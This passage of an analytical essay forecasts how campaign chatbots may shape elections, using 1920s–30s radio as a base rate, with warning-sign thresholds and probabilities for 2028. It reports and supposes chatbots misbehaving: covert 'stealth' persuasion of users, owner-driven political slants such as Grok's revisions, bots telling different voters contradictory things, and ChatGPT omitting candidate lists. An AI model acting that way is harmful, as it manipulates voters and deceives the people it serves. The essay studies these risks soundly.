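The result is still a reason not to rely on radio alone, since experts with a single analogy barely beat unaided judgment. Green and Armstrong give the example of American officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after looking only at the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most comparable site. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

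The parties, Coughlin and the Nazis all used radio in nearly the same decade, so their cases are close to a single analogy. Television, email and social media would be more useful additions. Recording the same four measurements for each would show whether the parties' four years with radio were typical or specific to the 1920s.

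## Where chatbots differ from radio, and the warning signs to watch

Radio's base rates apply to campaign chatbots only where the two media work alike. Where they differ, a forecaster has to adjust the estimates of how many people a message reaches, how many of them it persuades, or how long campaigns and lawmakers take to act.

### The voter has to take part

A family could listen to Father Coughlin on the radio while washing the dishes, but a texting bot persuades only people who write back. In the British experiments, though, a conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. If conversation had the same advantage over a radio speech, the median persuasion rate from the radio studies would rise from 19% to about 28%.

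Chatbots lose far more influence by needing a reply than they gain through conversation. With a reach of perhaps 1%, compared with Coughlin's 30%, the 2.9-point effect implied by radio's base rates falls to about 0.14 points. At the Wisconsin campaign's reply rate, it is nearer 0.01 points.

People who open a chatbot themselves are easier to reach, but they seldom talk to it about politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which used data released by Anthropic, found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Velez and colleagues cite a later Anthropic analysis of 250,000 conversations from late September, in which about 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Users asked for a voting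 recommendation in 0.01%, or about 25 conversations. Jonathan Nagler's much higher figure of 5 to 18% probably reflects a broader definition, since 5.75% of the Claude conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind.

Even 0.5% of conversations can involve many people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in the eight weeks before an election. If each had a 0.5% chance of being about the election, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.995⁸⁰, or 33%. The true share is lower because political conversations are concentrated among a few users. Pew puts it at 15% of chatbot users, or 8% of adults, which is roughly a quarter of the share Coughlin reached.

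This discount may be too harsh for obscure contests. One reader of the Free Systems analysis described using chatbots for county council races that get no news coverage, where a chatbot's answer may be all a voter learns. People also use chatbots to check other sources. Van Green found that 71% of those who ask them about the election do so to check something they came across elsewhere. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. They are probably right about presidential races. For a county race or a ballot measure, the 21-point shift measured for basic income is a more reasonable estimate than the 3.9 points measured for presidential candidates, and using it makes the estimated effect of each conversation about five times as large.

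### A different message for each voter

Parties tailored their radio speeches only crudely, as when Al Smith matched his subjects to the cities where he spoke. A bot can tailor its message to each voter at almost no cost, and campaigns already have software that helps them choose the words. Axios reports that Republicans use Aaru, which simulates groups of voters with AI agents, to predict how people will respond to an advertisement.

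Tailoring adds little persuasion. In the British study it added 0.43 points to an effect of about nine, an increase of roughly 5%. That would lift a persuasion rate of 19% to 20%. The best reason to expect more is that those bots had only a brief file on each person, whereas an assistant may hold years of private conversations. An eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues came closer to real use. Participants who trusted the assistant moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for those who did not. That gap could be due to chance, and even 0.060 is a sixth of the effect of one overt conversation. Until someone tests longer histories, a forecaster might allow for tailoring to increase persuasion by up to a fifth.

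Inconsistency is a bigger worry. Sanders and Schneier warned in 2023 that a bot could present a candidate's views differently to suit each voter, as demagogues have always done. It might tell a corn farmer that the candidate will protect ethanol subsidies and tell a commuter that she will cut them. But texts leave evidence, and if a bot holds 10,000 conversations and one voter in 200 posts a screenshot, reporters will have 50 to compare. The risk of exposure should restrain a presidential campaign more than a little-known outside group.

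### Owners and open models

The parties took four years to make radio routine, while xAI took about five months to start openly revising Grok's politics, so for a model's owner the adoption lag shrinks from years to months. Owners also have political interests. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers and leading industry figures gave to political groups before the midterms to elect candidates who favour their preferred policies. Much of what they want concerns AI regulation, so a forecaster should expect owners to steer answers about AI policy before answers about candidates.

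The effect would probably be small. If the 1-point shift from the stealth experiment applied to every adult who uses ChatGPT, about 43% of adults, the national vote would move by less than half a point. A company that pushed harder could lose customers. Velez and colleagues reran 437 opening messages from their stealth conversations, this time instructing the chatbot to persuade overtly, and scored both sets of replies with software that estimates which replies users prefer. The overt replies scored 0.41 standard deviations lower. That risk is smaller for an owner whose users already share his politics, because they may like the slant.

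Open-weight models have the opposite effect because they weaken gatekeepers. Coughlin needed about a year and a half to build his own network after CBS dropped him, but a campaign that an AI company refuses can turn to an open model. After OpenAI cut off the Dean Phillips bot, the committee behind it reportedly planned to do so, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. Several hundred broadcasters acting together eventually forced Coughlin off the air, but no group of AI companies could do the same to someone running an open model on rented computers.

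The excluded speaker would still have to find an audience. A downloaded model doesn't come with listeners, as Coughlin's independent stations did. App stores can refuse a bot, and phone companies can block its texts. Open models therefore make exclusion much harder but don't add much to the speaker's reach, so they matter most for someone who already has millions of followers.

### No shared audience

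Neighbours could discuss a fireside chat because they had heard Roosevelt say the same words. People who talk to a campaign bot have no shared broadcast to discuss. Campaigns still pay for large audiences. According to Wesleyan Media Project figures from June 2026, 43% of political advertising money was going to local broadcast television, 27% to television streamed over the internet and 15% to social media. Much of the spending on AI has also gone to reaching large audiences. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by mid-October the project had counted 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI, which cost at least $137 million.

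Chatbots lack radio's shared audience, which affects the comparison of persuasion rates. Wang compared whole counties, so the 28% for Coughlin includes any votes that his listeners changed by talking to their neighbours. The chatbot experiments measure only the effect on the person in the chat. If every five people Coughlin converted also converted one neighbour, his broadcasts alone would have persuaded about 23%. Nobody has measured how much his listeners talked to their neighbours, but a private chat probably leads to less of this talk. Cutting the radio rate by up to a third seems a fair allowance.

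A shared audience can also hurt a speaker, because it includes opponents. *Don't Panic Yet* cites research in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. A bot that talks only to people who reply avoids some of that backlash. The essay also reports that removing political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout or on views of the candidates. Large audiences do not guarantee large effects, so the cut for chatbots' lack of a shared audience may be close to zero.

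### Public broadcasts and private chats

Anyone with a radio could hear what Coughlin said, and in 1938 a station's announcer corrected him on the air. In a private chat, usually only the user and the companies running the bot can see the conversation. Users caught Grok's "white genocide" replies within hours because Grok posted them publicly on X.

The privacy of chatbot conversations probably delays rules more than it increases persuasion. The two fastest AI rules dealt partly with imitation, which recipients can record and play to a regulator. Three years after the first campaign bot, American law still has no general rule on what a chatbot tells a user in private. For that kind of rule, the five years Congress took to regulate radio are a better guide than the median of about two and a half years across the three countries. A forecaster might therefore double the expected delay before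 a rule.

A chatbot is in some ways easier to inspect than a radio speaker like Coughlin, because an auditor can ask it the same question as often as necessary and compare the answers. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who found that about 92 to 95% of answers on voting procedures were accurate and that accuracy was lower in Spanish, which an English-only audit would have missed.

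Researchers can also study real conversations if a company lets them. In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot in which Claude read a sample of users' conversations and answered a fixed set of questions written by outside researchers. The partners included METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But Anthropic chose the partners, and a company with something to hide would choose different partners or none. Campaign bots are even harder to study, since an auditor has to get onto the campaign's contact list. The public, anonymised logs that Sanders and Schneier proposed would solve that problem, though campaigns have little reason to publish them voluntarily.

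### Six warning signs

Each sign in the table has a precedent in radio and a threshold that someone outside the campaigns and companies can check.

| Sign | Radio precedent | Threshold | Data source | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party spending | Both parties spent at least 10% of their budgets on radio in 1928 | A national committee spends 10% of its budget, or $5 million in two years, on bots that talk to voters | Federal campaign-finance filings | Far below, as far as filings show |
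| Election audience | About a quarter of homes had a radio in 1928 | 25% of adults ask chatbots about an election | Pew surveys | 8% |
| Excluded speaker | CBS dropped Coughlin in 1931, and he built his own network | A figure whom a major AI company or platform has refused runs a bot with a million monthly users | Estimates of web traffic and app downloads | No known case |
| Sudden slant | Nazi campaign broadcasts began two days after Hitler took office | A large one-way shift in answers within 30 days of a new owner or government | Repeated audits with fixed questions | Grok made a large enough shift in 2025, but without a new owner |
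| Unequal access | La Follette's complaint of 1924 | Three formal complaints by candidates in one election cycle | Regulators' and courts' records | No known case |
| Lost disclosure | The FCC repealed the Fairness Doctrine in 1987 | California or North Dakota repeals its bot rule, or a court strikes one down | Statutes and court rulings | Both rules in force |

The warning sign for spending needs a dollar threshold as well as a percentage because bots are cheap. A committee with a $200 million budget would have to spend $20 million to reach 10%. If each text cost 3 cents, which is a guess, that would buy about 670 million texts, more than two for every adult. The lower trigger of $5 million is about a tenth of the $53 million that Democratic committees paid two texting platforms in 2024, according to *2024 Campaign Tech & Digital Spending*, a dashboard of federal filings. Republicans paid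 a comparable platform $2.3 million.

By September 2026 the Republican National Committee had paid OpenAI roughly $9,700, more than any other political spender, according to a *Washington Post* analysis quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). The Federal Election Commission reported that all party committees together spent $664 million in 2025. Even if the Republican committee accounted for only a tenth of that, its payments to OpenAI would be about 0.015% of a year's spending. However, the filings miss a lot of AI use. A campaign's texting supplier may pay for the model, and consultants expect campaigns to leave more AI work to outside groups.

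The share of adults who ask chatbots about an election is a better measure of the election audience than the share who use chatbots. Half of adults already use them, but most of those users never ask about elections.

The threshold of one million users for an excluded speaker is far below even the lowest estimate of Coughlin's audience, 12 million. The threshold should be low because a warning is useful only if it comes early. Forecasters should discount the operator's own user figures, just as historians should discount some of the claims about Coughlin's audience.

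An auditor could measure a sudden slant by asking the same 40 or so questions every week and counting how many answers move each way. A sensible threshold is a net shift of at least 15% of the questions, counted as the answers that moved one way minus those that moved the other. Grok's July 2025 change would have crossed it, since more than half of its answers moved right and about a third moved left. Companies' own tests could help, and Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company measures political bias in Claude. But the owner may be the one changing the answers, so outside audits should count for more.

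Candidates already have grounds to complain of unequal access. In the *Post*'s tests, ChatGPT wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate, which OpenAI's rules forbid, and refused the same request later that day. A campaign that was refused could fairly object if its rival got the email. In its 2026 audit, the nonprofit States United Democracy Center found no factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, but ChatGPT left out the list of candidates in 88.9% of its answers to questions about governors' races. Such omissions may hurt little-known challengers more than well-known governors, because the list may be the only mention a challenger would have had.

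The repeal of a disclosure rule can be a sign of what a government plans, as well as a change in what it permits. Papen let the Nazis onto German radio in June 1932 because he wanted their support. A repeal in the year before an election therefore deserves more attention than one just after it. In the United States, court rulings are a more likely threat to these rules than repeal. More than 30 states limit campaign deepfakes, and opponents have challenged some of those laws as unconstitutional, Slashdot reports. Disclosure rules restrict speech less, so they have a better chance of surviving a challenge.

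### Forecasts for the 2028 elections

The probabilities below start from the base rates and then allow for the differences between the two media.

| Forecast, for election day on 7 November 2028 unless stated | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both major parties' presidential campaigns or national committees use bots that converse with voters by text or phone throughout the autumn | 55% |
| At least 12% of adults tell Pew that they use chatbots for information about the 2028 elections | 65% |
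| At least 25% of adults say so | 5% |
| A federal law requiring campaign chatbots to identify themselves is in force | 8% |
| An independent audit finds a net 15% shift within 30 days in a leading chatbot's political answers, for any reason, during 2027 or 2028 | 50% |
| By the end of 2029, a published randomised experiment finds that a campaign bot shifted the presidential vote by at least one point among everyone the campaign contacted | 3% |

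The first forecast starts from the 60% estimate for routine use. Some evidence supports a higher estimate. The share of political consultants who use AI every day rose from 34% to 57% in a year, and a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would soon be making persuasive phone calls. The parties also copy each other, as they did with radio. But the forecast requires both parties to use bots, and Democrats have been warier of AI. Campaigns may also hide their use of bots, which would make a correct forecast look wrong.

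The Pew forecasts start from 8% in 2026. That rises to almost 10% if the share of adults using chatbots grows from 49% to 60%, the ceiling that Pew's survey of non-users suggests. A presidential election also draws more interest than a midterm. Free Systems expected 40 to 45% of adults to vote in 2026, while about 60% usually vote in presidential years, and adjusting for that difference raises the estimate to about 14%. Interest in elections seems to bring people to chatbots, since the share of Claude conversations about politics rose by about a fifth in states that held primaries in May 2026. Reaching 25% would require the 8% to triple in two years.

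Congress took five years and three months to regulate candidates' use of radio. The same lag from December 2023 would end in March 2029, four months after the November 2028 election. Congress could move faster if a scandal forced it to. But the radio rule passed as part of a law that stations needed for other reasons, and it is not certain that a similar bill will include a chatbot rule.

Grok's owner, xAI, changed the chatbot's political instructions several times in 2025. That alone would justify a probability well above 50% that some leading chatbot shifts as sharply in the next two years, but someone also has to be measuring when it happens. The *New York Times* could reconstruct Grok's earlier answers only because xAI had published its prompts. A gradual change between versions would not count.

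A one-point effect on the presidential vote would need far more conversations than campaigns now get. If each conversation had a 3.9-point effect, a quarter of all the voters contacted would have to hold one. Even with a 21-point effect, about 5% would. The 3% estimate mostly allows for the possibility that a small experiment shows a large effect by chance.
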